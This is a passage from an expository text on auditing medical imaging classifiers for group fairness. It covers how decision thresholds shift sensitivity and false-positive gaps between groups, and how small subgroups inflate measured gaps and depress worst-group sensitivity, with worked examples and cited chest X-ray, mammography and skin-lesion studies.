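In 2025, Yang and colleagues examined a newer kind of model, CheXzero, a vision-language model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. To test for pneumonia, a user gives it an image and two sentences, one saying that the patient has pneumonia and one saying that the patient does not. The model computes which sentence is closer to the image. Because its training used no disease labels, it might be expected to pick up less bias from human labelling.

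On 666 CheXpert images, the model's AUROC was 0.917 for an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest, containing the heart), 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.938 for fluid around the lungs. It matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists. But for all three findings, the share of cases it missed varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' share did. The differences were especially large between white men and Black women. The radiologists read the same images, so harder images in some groups cannot alone explain the model's larger gaps.

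The study's largest test used 357,167 images from MIMIC-CXR and the label "no finding". CheXzero classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. With more than 25,000 images in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though the labels again came from software.

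Yang and colleagues then selected 48 findings from PadChest, a Spanish collection, that appeared in more than 100 images and for which the model had an AUROC of at least 0.7. For 31 of these findings, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

These counts are less impressive than they look, because some findings were rare. The largest difference between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images. The published 95% interval is 22.5 to 26.0, but if about half the images were of women, the usual formula gives an interval of at least 11 points either way. A difference of 5 points in a finding this rare could easily be due to chance.

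The study also compared CheXzero with a conventional DenseNet trained on labelled images. For "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero's AUROC was 0.85 and the DenseNet's was 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps there for every attribute, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. A hospital choosing between them could not have told from the AUROCs which model would have smaller gaps among its own patients, and relying on a test of the gaps at another hospital could have led it to choose the wrong one.

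### What group sensitivities add, and what they omit

Overall accuracy is a fair estimate of the share of correct calls in a population with the same prevalence and mix of groups as the test set. That can matter to a laboratory that wants to know how many results it will have to correct. But overall accuracy is poor evidence about missed cases, and almost no evidence about missed cases in a small group. Calculating sensitivity for each group measures missed cases directly.

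Worst-group sensitivity and the true-positive-rate gap do not measure false alarms, however. In Yang and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR results, the model tended to wrongly flag fewer healthy people in the groups where it missed more disease.

The three-group example has the same pattern. For every 1,000 patients, the classifier makes these errors:

| Group | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
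| A | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 76 |

Group C has 30 more missed cases and 36 fewer false alarms than group A. If a missed case does the same harm as a false alarm, group C is slightly better off, as its higher accuracy suggests. It is worse off if a missed case does more than 36 / 30 = 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the 9-to-1 ratio implied by a 10% risk threshold, the errors in group C do as much harm as 396 false alarms, and those in group A do as much as 162.

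## How the decision threshold changes the gap

One group can have more missed cases and fewer false alarms than another simply because its scores are lower. Even if the classifier separates the sick from the healthy equally well in both groups, a common threshold flags a smaller share of the sick and of the healthy in the lower-scoring group.

Suppose a classifier scores patients in two new groups, A and B, and the scores of the sick and of the healthy in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, both averages are 0.5 lower, at −0.5 and 1.5. Because the standard deviations are all equal, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages. That distance is 2 in both groups, so both have an AUROC of Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution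 below *x*.

At a threshold *t*, sensitivity is Φ(2 − *t*) in group A and Φ(1.5 − *t*) in group B. The gap depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | TPR gap | FPR, A | FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
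| 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The gap peaks at 20 percentage points when the threshold is 1.75, halfway between the two groups' average scores for sick patients. It approaches zero only when the threshold is so low that nearly everyone tests positive, or so high that nearly nobody does.

A threshold of 0.5 in group B gives the same sensitivity and FPR as a threshold of 1 in group A. The two groups have the same ROC curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching."

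### Reading sensitivity and FPR together

If one group has both lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than another, its scores are probably shifted downward, and a lower threshold would raise both rates. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* describes such a group as under-diagnosed, and a group with high values of both as over-diagnosed.

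If a group has lower sensitivity and an equal or higher FPR, the classifier discriminates less well in that group, at least around the threshold in use. A shift in scores alone can't produce this combination, because sensitivity and the FPR rise and fall together along a ROC curve. Suppose healthy patients in group B had a mean score of 0.5 instead of −0.5. At a threshold of 1, sensitivity would still be 0.69, but the FPR would be 0.31 and the AUROC only 0.76. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise sensitivity to 0.84, but half of the healthy patients would then get a false alarm. In the original group B, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises sensitivity by the same amount, with an FPR of only 0.16.

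A group with both a lower sensitivity and a lower FPR can still have weaker discrimination. In the three-group hospital example, group C had a sensitivity of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.04, against 0.90 and 0.08 in group A. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering group C's threshold until its FPR reached 0.08 would raise its sensitivity to about 0.73, leaving more than half of the 30-point gap.

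The best check is therefore to compare the groups' sensitivities at the same FPR, using each group's ROC curve. Youden's J (sensitivity minus the FPR) is a rougher guide because it varies along the curve. At a threshold of 1, J is 0.68 in group A and 0.62 in the original group B, although their curves are identical. All these comparisons require enough patients to estimate the rates well.

### How the rule for choosing a threshold moves the gap

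Researchers usually choose one threshold by applying a rule to all patients together. If groups A and B are equally large and the disease is equally common in both, the usual rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum F1, prevalence 50% | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Overall FPR of 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
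| Maximum Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Overall sensitivity of 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Maximum F1, prevalence 10% | 1.46 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The F1 rule gives the smallest gap at some disease prevalences and the largest at others. F1 equals twice the number of detected cases, divided by the number of positive calls plus the number of sick patients. If a patient has probability *p* of disease, calling that patient positive adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for accurate probabilities is therefore half the highest achievable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives it with calculus. At 10% prevalence the best F1 in the example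 is 0.60, so the rule calls a patient positive at a 30% probability of disease.

The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the prevalence and the quality of the classifier, not on how much harm a missed case does. Lipton and colleagues point out that for an uninformative classifier, maximizing F1 means classifying everyone as positive. Sensitivity would then be 1 in every group, and the TPR gap would be zero.

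Youden's J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight at any prevalence. Recent work also uses two similar rules. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) uses the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are about equal in a validation set, and Sutariya and Petersen maximise the geometric mean of the two. All three rules give a threshold of 0.75 in this symmetrical example, but they can differ on real scores.

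Fixing sensitivity at 0.80 guarantees that figure only for all patients combined, and the combined figure depends mostly on the large groups. If group A had nine times as many sick patients as group B, the threshold would be 1.10, and sensitivity would be 0.82 in group A and 0.66 in group B.

The threshold rule also affects the gap on real images. *FairREAD* (2024), which presents a method for making image classifiers fairer, reports one model's equalized-odds gap under four threshold rules. This gap reflects differences in both sensitivity and the FPR. Averaged over diseases, it was 0.129 with a rule called "min-gap", 0.155 with the geometric mean, 0.176 with Youden's J and 0.377 with the default threshold. Accuracy was about 0.74 under the first three rules and 0.87 under the default, so choosing the rule with the highest accuracy would have produced the largest gap.

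No single threshold can close the gap between groups A and B unless it labels everyone or nobody positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of ways to make vendor-controlled early warning systems fairer, found a similar limit in practice. One of its methods, GetFair, searches for the single threshold with the best weighted sum of fairness and accuracy. Once fairness had at least 70% of the weight, the search returned to thresholds near 0.50, which gave almost the same results as no correction.

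### From "underdiagnosis" to a shifted operating point

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray classifiers labeled sick patients as healthy more often in groups that medicine has historically served badly. In MIMIC-CXR, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The National Institutes of Health collection was an exception. Men and patients over 80 had the highest rates there, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" images of patients over 80.

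The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (fewer healthy patients called sick). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a classifier that was merely noisier for some groups would make more errors of both kinds in those groups. They concluded that the classifier was selectively mistaking patients in the underdiagnosed groups for healthy, and that it might be amplifying underdiagnosis by doctors, since the labels came from clinical records.

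The inverse relation is good evidence that extra noise is not the whole explanation. But groups A and B show the same relation, even though the classifier separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both. We therefore can't conclude from this pattern that the classifier is worse at recognising disease in the under-served groups, or that it learned the shift from doctors' mistakes, though the patients it misses go without care whatever the cause.

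Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made a related objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. They argued that a single threshold should be expected to produce different error rates when groups differ in age and disease prevalence. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of images of women under 40. They added that adjusting thresholds can correct this kind of disparity but not one caused by wrong labels.

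A difference in prevalence alone could produce the shift between groups A and B. Suppose that 20% of group A and 8.4% of group B have the disease, and that the classifier detects this difference, perhaps from signs of age in the images. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of disease are then 1 lower in group B for the same evidence of disease. One unit on the example's score scale corresponds to 2 in log odds, so the scores in group B are 0.5 lower. These scores reflect the risk correctly, yet the TPR gap at a threshold of 1 is 15 percentage points.

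Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined both ranking and error rates in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and chose thresholds that gave an overall FPR of 0.20. The table shows their MIMIC-CXR results, with the "no finding" rates converted into rates for "any disease".

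| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| FPR | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Any disease: AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Black patients had the lowest sensitivity and the lowest FPR in both comparisons, although their AUROC was at least as high as that of white patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that most such shifts mean a model performs differently in a group, but not necessarily worse. They made an exception for fluid around the lungs in CheXpert. After they balanced the test set by race, age and prevalence, the AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. Sensitivity and the FPR were again both lower for Black patients, so someone looking only at those two rates would have inferred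 a simple shift.

Sutariya and Petersen repeated the comparison with one X-ray per patient. They trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 1,757 images, aiming for 35 examples of each label from each of five race groups. Sensitivity to any disease differed significantly between the groups, but AUROC did not. A test of this size could miss a modest difference in AUROC. The ROC curves of white and Black patients are more persuasive, because they were nearly the same and the common threshold fell at a different point for each group.

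### The same result in 117 models

These studies covered only one or two kinds of neural network and a few labels. In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine image encoders. An encoder is a network that converts an image into a list of numbers. A simple statistical model calculated the score from those numbers. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to give a sensitivity of 0.80 on validation images.

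The researchers compared race groups within each hospital because differences between these groups in a mixed dataset may really be differences between hospitals. Their test accounted for chance and for repeated images of the same patient.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| In sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| In FPR | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in FPR | 0.118 | 0.059 |
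| Median difference in FPR expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Models in which one group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity | 60 | 48 |
| Number expected if the two rates were unrelated | 29 | 39 |

In the median MIMIC-CXR model, the group with the highest FPR had 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding than the group with the lowest. The group with the lowest FPR also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected from a shift. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 0.13 and a median sensitivity of 0.50, compared with 0.28 and 0.70 for white patients. This tendency was much weaker in CheXpert.

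An audit of sensitivity alone would have found no significant race difference in either hospital. This is weak evidence that the groups had equal sensitivity, because most images don't show a given finding, so far fewer images are available to estimate sensitivity than to estimate the FPR. The AUROC comparison could also have missed real differences, since in MIMIC-CXR a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

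Changing how the encoder was trained did not remove the differences in FPR. The median difference was 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each race category, 0.092 for the public encoders and 0.093 for an encoder with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they didn't test any way of changing thresholds. Their advice applies less well to age, because AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, and changing thresholds cannot remove a difference in AUROC.

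### Setting a threshold for each group

Giving group B a threshold of 0.5 and leaving group A's at 1 equalises both sensitivity and the FPR without retraining the classifier. Hardt and colleagues show that one threshold per group is always enough to equalise sensitivity if the ROC curves are continuous. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), such thresholds are also the optimal way to equalise sensitivity or the FPR alone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, describes a tool, Threshold Optimizer, that finds these thresholds automatically.

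Equalising both rates is harder if the curves differ. In the version of group B with an AUROC of 0.76, sensitivity is 0.69 and the FPR is 0.31 at a threshold of 1. This group's curve lies below group A's everywhere except the two ends, so no useful pair of thresholds gives both groups the same rates. One way to equalise them is to lower group A's threshold to 0.17 and then discard 28% of its positive calls at random. This makes the classifier worse for group A without helping anyone in group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that such a step is ethically desirable, and it is hard to see how a hospital could justify it to the patients whose results it discarded.

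Small groups are a more common obstacle. If a hospital sets a group's threshold so that the classifier detects 16 of 20 known cases, the true sensitivity at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. Combining attributes makes the groups smaller and increases the number of thresholds. Two sexes, four age bands and five race categories make 40 groups, which means 520 thresholds for 13 findings.

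Race is also an unreliable basis for a threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that how people describe their own race can vary with age, social position and how long they have lived in a society. About 100,000 of the MIMIC-CXR images have no record of race, and a hospital would need another rule for such patients. Thresholds based on race could also give two patients with the same score different results, which anti-discrimination law may forbid, depending on where the hospital operates. Glocker and colleagues say that developers of technical corrections must consider regulatory requirements.

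When the scores reflect risk accurately, separate thresholds also treat patients with equal risks differently. In the prevalence example, group A's threshold of 1 corresponds to a 20% risk of disease and group B's threshold of 0.5 to a risk of 8.4%. The classifier would call a patient in group B positive at a 10% risk but a patient in group A negative at 15%. The hospital would accept up to four false alarms for each case found in group A and up to eleven in group B. But if group B's scores understate its risk, a lower threshold for that group corrects the error and treats equal risks equally. The hospital should check whether the scores match the observed risk in each group before changing the thresholds.

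Anyone correcting the gap should check which group is disadvantaged. Two of the six correction methods tested in *Fairness Theatre* favoured a group that was already better off, because they identified the disadvantaged group by its size.

A hospital that can't or won't use race could lower the common threshold. Moving it from 1 to 0.5 raises sensitivity in the original group B from 0.69 to 0.84, just as a separate threshold would, and narrows the gap from 15 to 9 points. But it also raises the FPR in group A from 0.16 to 0.31. Separate thresholds would spare 15 in every 100 healthy patients in group A a false alarm, which may or may not be worth the legal and practical trouble.

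Thresholds can also depend on how the image was taken. The heart looks larger when the X-ray beam enters from the front of the chest than when it enters from the back, and *CARE-X* (2026) uses separate thresholds for the two views to detect an enlarged heart or a widened mediastinum. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which Lotter reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing a threshold for each view. This method doesn't require knowing a patient's race, but it can help only to the extent that the mix of views differs between groups.

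Another option is to change the training so that scores are more comparable across groups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* adds a training penalty that uses group membership, which isn't used to classify a new patient. On the study's glaucoma data, the penalty reduced a combined measure of disparity in sensitivity and FPR from 0.354 to 0.226, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

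## Why small groups exaggerate the gap and lower the worst score

The reliability of a group's sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the group have the disease, not on the group's total size. In a group of 1,000 patients where 1% have the disease, sensitivity is calculated from ten people, so detecting one more of them raises it by 10 percentage points.

Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is 0.85, meaning it would detect 85% of a very large number of patients with the condition. In random samples of ten such patients, it would detect all ten about 20% of the time and seven or fewer about 18% of the time. Two groups for which it works equally well could therefore have observed sensitivities of 1.00 and 0.70.

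The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*), where *s* is the true sensitivity and *n* is the number of positives. For a true sensitivity of 0.85, the standard error is 0.11 with 10 positives, 0.08 with 20, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 500. Halving the standard error requires four times as many positives.

Several images of one patient carry less information than the same number of images of different patients, because the classifier tends to get all of one patient's images right or all of them wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that the difference in sensitivity expected by chance between groups was typically 1.44 times as large when they allowed for repeated images as when they treated every image as independent. Halving the number of positives would increase the difference by roughly the same factor.

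### Why the highest value is too high and the lowest too low

A single group's observed sensitivity is right on average, because chance errors cancel out over many tests. But the highest of several observed sensitivities is too high on average. Suppose five groups all have a true sensitivity of 0.85. The first group's observed sensitivity averages 0.85. The highest of the five is never below the first group's and is usually above it, so it averages more than 0.85. By the same reasoning, the lowest averages less than 0.85, and both errors widen the TPR gap.

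*Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), a paper on measuring fairness in the labour market, derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. The result also holds when the groups' true values differ.

The normal approximation gives the size of the error. If *K* groups have *n* positives each and the same true sensitivity *s*, then:

expected gap ≈ *d* × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

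Here *d* is the average difference between the highest and lowest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two groups, 1.69 for three, 2.33 for five, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. For five groups with a true sensitivity of 0.85, the results are:

| Positives per group | Expected gap | Expected worst-group sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
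| 500 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The true gap is zero in every row, and the true worst-group sensitivity is 0.85. With 20 positives per group, an analyst should expect a measured gap of 19 points even when the classifier is equally sensitive in all five groups.

Real differences between groups reduce the exaggeration but don't always remove it. If two groups have true sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.80 and 20 positives each, the observed gap averages about 0.10, twice the true gap. In roughly a quarter of tests, the group with the higher true sensitivity would score lower. If the true sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.60, with 100 positives each, the observed gap would average almost exactly the true 0.30.

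A single small group can distort both the gap and the worst score. Suppose four groups have 500 positives each, a fifth has 20, and the classifier's true sensitivity is 0.85 in every group. The small group would have the lowest observed sensitivity in about 37% of tests and the highest in about 42%. The gap would therefore depend on those 20 patients in nearly four out of five tests.

Mean group sensitivity doesn't have this bias, because each group's estimate is right on average. But it weights every group equally, so the fifth group in the same example contributes 86% of the mean's variance, even though it has only 1% of the positives.

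### How adding groups widens the gap

Dividing the same patients into more groups leaves fewer positives in each group and makes an extreme value more likely to occur by chance. The next table divides 1,000 positives equally among the groups, again with a true sensitivity of 0.85 in every group.

| Groups | Positives per group | Expected gap | Expected worst-group sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
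| 5 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

An audit by ten age bands would tend to find a much larger gap than an audit by sex, even if the classifier's true sensitivity were the same across all ages and both sexes.

Lum and colleagues checked whether other summaries of group differences have the same problem. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, with true performance spread evenly from a chosen lower limit up to 0.9. They ran each set-up 1,000 times and compared the average result with the true value. They tested six summaries: the highest value minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, the largest distance from the mean, the average distance from the mean, the variance, and a measure of inequality from economics. All six overstated the differences, and the error grew with the number of groups.

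Using all the groups instead of only the two extremes therefore does not remove the exaggeration. The observed variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error. In another of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true value of 0.8, so the true variance is zero. The observed variance still averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest groups would be about 28 points.

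Lum and colleagues point out that the steady growth of the error depends on the groups being equal in size. An attribute with a few very unequal groups can produce a larger error than one with many equal groups. The smallest groups cause most of the error, so an analyst can't judge the risk from the number of groups alone.

Lum and colleagues also trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set had about 14,650 people, but the oldest of the eight age groups had only about 15 (0.1%), and only those earning more than $50,000 count towards the true positive rate. Without any correction, the true positive rates appeared to differ between race groups and between age groups by more than chance could explain. After subtracting the variation due to sampling, the researchers could no longer rule out that the rates were equal.

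### The emphysema gap of 1.00

The largest possible TPR gap is 1.00, which means the classifier detects every case in one group and none in another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported a gap of that size in *CheXclusion*, for emphysema between age groups in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The model's AUROC for emphysema was 0.897, so it was generally good at telling patients with the disease from those without.

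The likely cause is a very small number of positives. Patients over 80 supplied 1.01% of the NIH images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided the data the same way in their 2021 study and had 6,373 images in the NIH test set, of which about 64 would be of patients over 80. The study counted 37 images in this age group with no finding, which leaves about 27 showing any disease. The collection has 14 disease labels, so probably only a handful of the 27 showed emphysema, perhaps one or two, and with a single positive, sensitivity can only be 0 or 1.

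This is strong circumstantial evidence rather than proof. Another group, such as patients under 20, could also have had very few cases of emphysema. But a model this good seems very unlikely to detect all of one large group's cases and none of another's. In the 2021 study, the researchers suggested small numbers as a reason for unusual results among patients over 80.

Averaging over five training runs couldn't correct for small groups, because all five models were tested on the same images. If a group's only emphysema case was a hard one, every model could miss it. The average sensitivity would then be zero, with no variation between runs, and a confidence interval based on the runs would make that figure look exact.

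The emphysema result also raises the average age gap over the 14 NIH labels from 0.37 to 0.413. An average of 0.37 is still large, but the other 13 gaps were calculated using the same small age group.

### A screening study with 45,602 women and 723 positives

Large studies have the same difficulty when the disease is rare. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if Google software replaced the second of the two people who read each mammogram in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Of the 45,602 women from two London screening centres, only 723 counted as positives, even counting those whose cancers appeared between screening rounds or at the next round, about three years later. These later cancers are hard to see at the first screening, which is why overall sensitivity was only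 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it.

Warren and colleagues compared the two ways of reading in 29 subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density and make of X-ray machine. Twenty-five of the subgroups had fewer than 300 positives. Even with 300 positives, the margin of error for a sensitivity near 50% is almost 6 percentage points either way.

Among women whose images came from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with the software than with two human readers (95% confidence interval, 14.3 points lower to no difference), one of the less favourable results. This subgroup had only 35 positives, so the difference amounts to two women. It could still reflect a real problem, but the data are too few to show whether it does. Siemens images made up only 0.9% of those used to train the software, which is a plausible reason for worse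 performance, and the software had also done worse on images from these machines before a further pair of readers settled disagreements.

The study had 1,106 women of mixed ethnicity. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole study, about 18 had cancer and 1,088 did not. The standard error would then be about 12 percentage points for their sensitivity and half a point for their specificity. A study can therefore precisely estimate how often a group gets false alarms but reveal very little about how often its cancers are missed.

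### Finer groups and combinations of attributes

A gap that grows when researchers use finer groups may reflect noise, a real difference hidden within the broader groups, or both. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of neural network on each of two collections of skin images to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. They measured the gaps first between three skin-tone groups and then between six. The TPR gap grew by 2.8 to 10.5 points across all eight combinations of network and collection, and the average gap rose from 20.9 to 28.6 points.

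The size of the increase in the gap is more informative than its direction, because the gap could not have shrunk if the six groups came from splitting the three. If the groups were equally large and all the differences were due to chance, going from three groups to six would roughly double the gap. It grew by 37%, which weakly suggests that part of the gap is real. The evidence is weak because the groups weren't equally large, and a group of dark-skinned patients that was already very small could have dominated the gap under both schemes.

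Paxton and colleagues note that a few errors can strongly affect the results for a group with few images, and they attribute the especially large increases in the F1 gap partly to this. They also found that performance rose and fell along the range of skin tones, so the average for a broad group can combine tones with good performance and tones with poor performance. They propose treating skin tone as a continuous quantity, which avoids arbitrary boundaries between groups, but they acknowledge that this can't make up for a lack of dark-skinned patients.

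Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give an example based on European conditions in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Three binary attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. The breast-screening study had 723 positives, so at least 1,869 of these groups would contain no positives.

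Even forty groups, formed for example from ethnicity, age and machine, would be too many for that study. Each would have 18 positives on average. If the true sensitivity were 49% in every group, the expected gap by chance alone would be about 50 percentage points.

Combinations of attributes are still worth examining because they can reveal gaps that single attributes hide, as in the bar-exam study by Ghosh and colleagues. The researchers accept that combining attributes inevitably creates very small groups, and they suggest adding measures of statistical significance and developing rules of thumb for forming the groups. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets users limit how many attributes to combine.

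### Minimum-size rules

Many researchers exclude groups below some minimum size, but they disagree on what to count and how high to set the minimum. Lotfinia and colleagues required at least 20 images, including at least one positive, but a group with only one positive can only have a sensitivity of 0 or 1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues excluded groups with 15 or fewer members from their 2021 study. Warren and colleagues left subgroups with a single positive out of their main chart but kept them in the published data.

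In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), a study of models that predict patients' risk, estimates of the false negative rate were highly variable in groups with fewer than ten missed cases. The study's own method gave useful estimates for a group with eleven missed cases. The number of positives in each group was larger, because it also includes the cases the model detected.

A minimum group size based on positives makes more sense than one based on images or patients. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, one test set had 1,500 chest X-rays but only between 3 and 19 positives for each of five rare findings. Dividing these by sex or age left many groups with five or fewer positives. Such groups could still have met a minimum of 20 images.

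None of these minimums removes the bias. Five groups with 20 positives each would meet most of them and still have an expected gap of 0.19. A much higher minimum would reduce the bias but exclude more patients, and the excluded group may be the one at greatest risk. In the three-group hospital example, a minimum of 150 positives excluded group C, which had the lowest sensitivity. Chance can't explain group C's result, because if its true sensitivity equaled the pooled 0.858, its observed 0.60 on 100 positives would be more than seven standard errors too low.

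Even ten positives can provide strong evidence if the result is bad enough. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.85 would detect three or fewer of ten positives in only about one of every 7,000 such samples. A fixed minimum number of positives would exclude this result along with the uninformative ones.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue on moral grounds against giving small groups less protection. They criticise a measure, proposed by Kearns and colleagues, that multiplies each group's deviation from the overall result by the group's share of the data. If the permitted value is 0.01, a classifier can never fail on a group that makes up less than 1% of the data, even if it is wrong about every member. The measure also discourages developers from collecting more data on a small group, because doing so could make a passing classifier fail. A deviation of 70 points counts as 0.007 when the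 group is 1% of the data but as 0.14 when it is 20%.

A minimum-size rule has a similar flaw. If a classifier does badly in a group just above the minimum, its developer could shrink the published gap by removing a few patients from that group so that it falls below the minimum and is excluded. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. But they also warn that developers who accept exaggerated gaps as accurate may retrain a model unnecessarily and make it worse for everyone.

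The most defensible compromise is to list every group in the table, with its positives and detected cases, but calculate the gap and worst-group sensitivity only from groups above a minimum number of positives. The analyst should set this minimum before seeing the results. The excluded groups should be named beside the gap and their sensitivity described as unknown, so that readers don't assume the classifier works well for them.

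Patients with no recorded group also need to be accounted for. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, changing the thresholds lowered the worst-group miss rate for rare findings to 0.157 by sex and 0.133 by age, compared with 0.269 for all patients together. The worst group's miss rate would normally be higher than the overall rate. It was probably lower here because only 49% of the images had a usable record of sex and 31% a record of age, so many of the missed cases belonged to no group.

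### Merging small groups

Merging groups keeps every patient in the analysis and gives the combined group more positives, but the combined figure may not be accurate for any of the original groups. In the hospital example, merging groups B and C hid group C's low sensitivity.

Results for a group called "Others" are especially hard to interpret. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) put race categories with fewer than 20 patients into such a group before comparing the best and worst results. The groups were Asian, White and "Others" in one dataset, and White, "Others" and "Not reported" in the second, which had no separate Asian group. "Others" therefore covers different people in the two datasets, and a difference between its two results can't be clearly tied to any particular population.

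Merging groups is easier to justify when they are medically similar and the analyst chooses them in advance. Neighbouring age bands are better candidates than unrelated ethnic groups. A statistical model can be a compromise between merging groups and keeping them separate, and *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes one for estimating performance in small groups. Such estimates depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the patient data.

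More direct evidence about a small group requires more positives from it. Warren and colleagues found that detailed ethnic groups were too small to analyse, and they call for enriched datasets, which include extra patients from small groups, alongside representative ones. At the rates in their study, a representative sample would need about 260,000 women to include 100 positives of mixed ethnicity. Collecting known cancers from that group would require far fewer women. Since sensitivity is calculated only from positives, the extra cancers would not distort it, provided that they resemble the cancers in women who attend ordinary screening.

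## How to put intervals, tests and sample sizes on the results

### An interval for each group

Every sensitivity in a results table comes from a sample of patients, so it needs a confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The textbook interval is the observed sensitivity plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly in small groups. For example, if a classifier detects all ten of a group's cases, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

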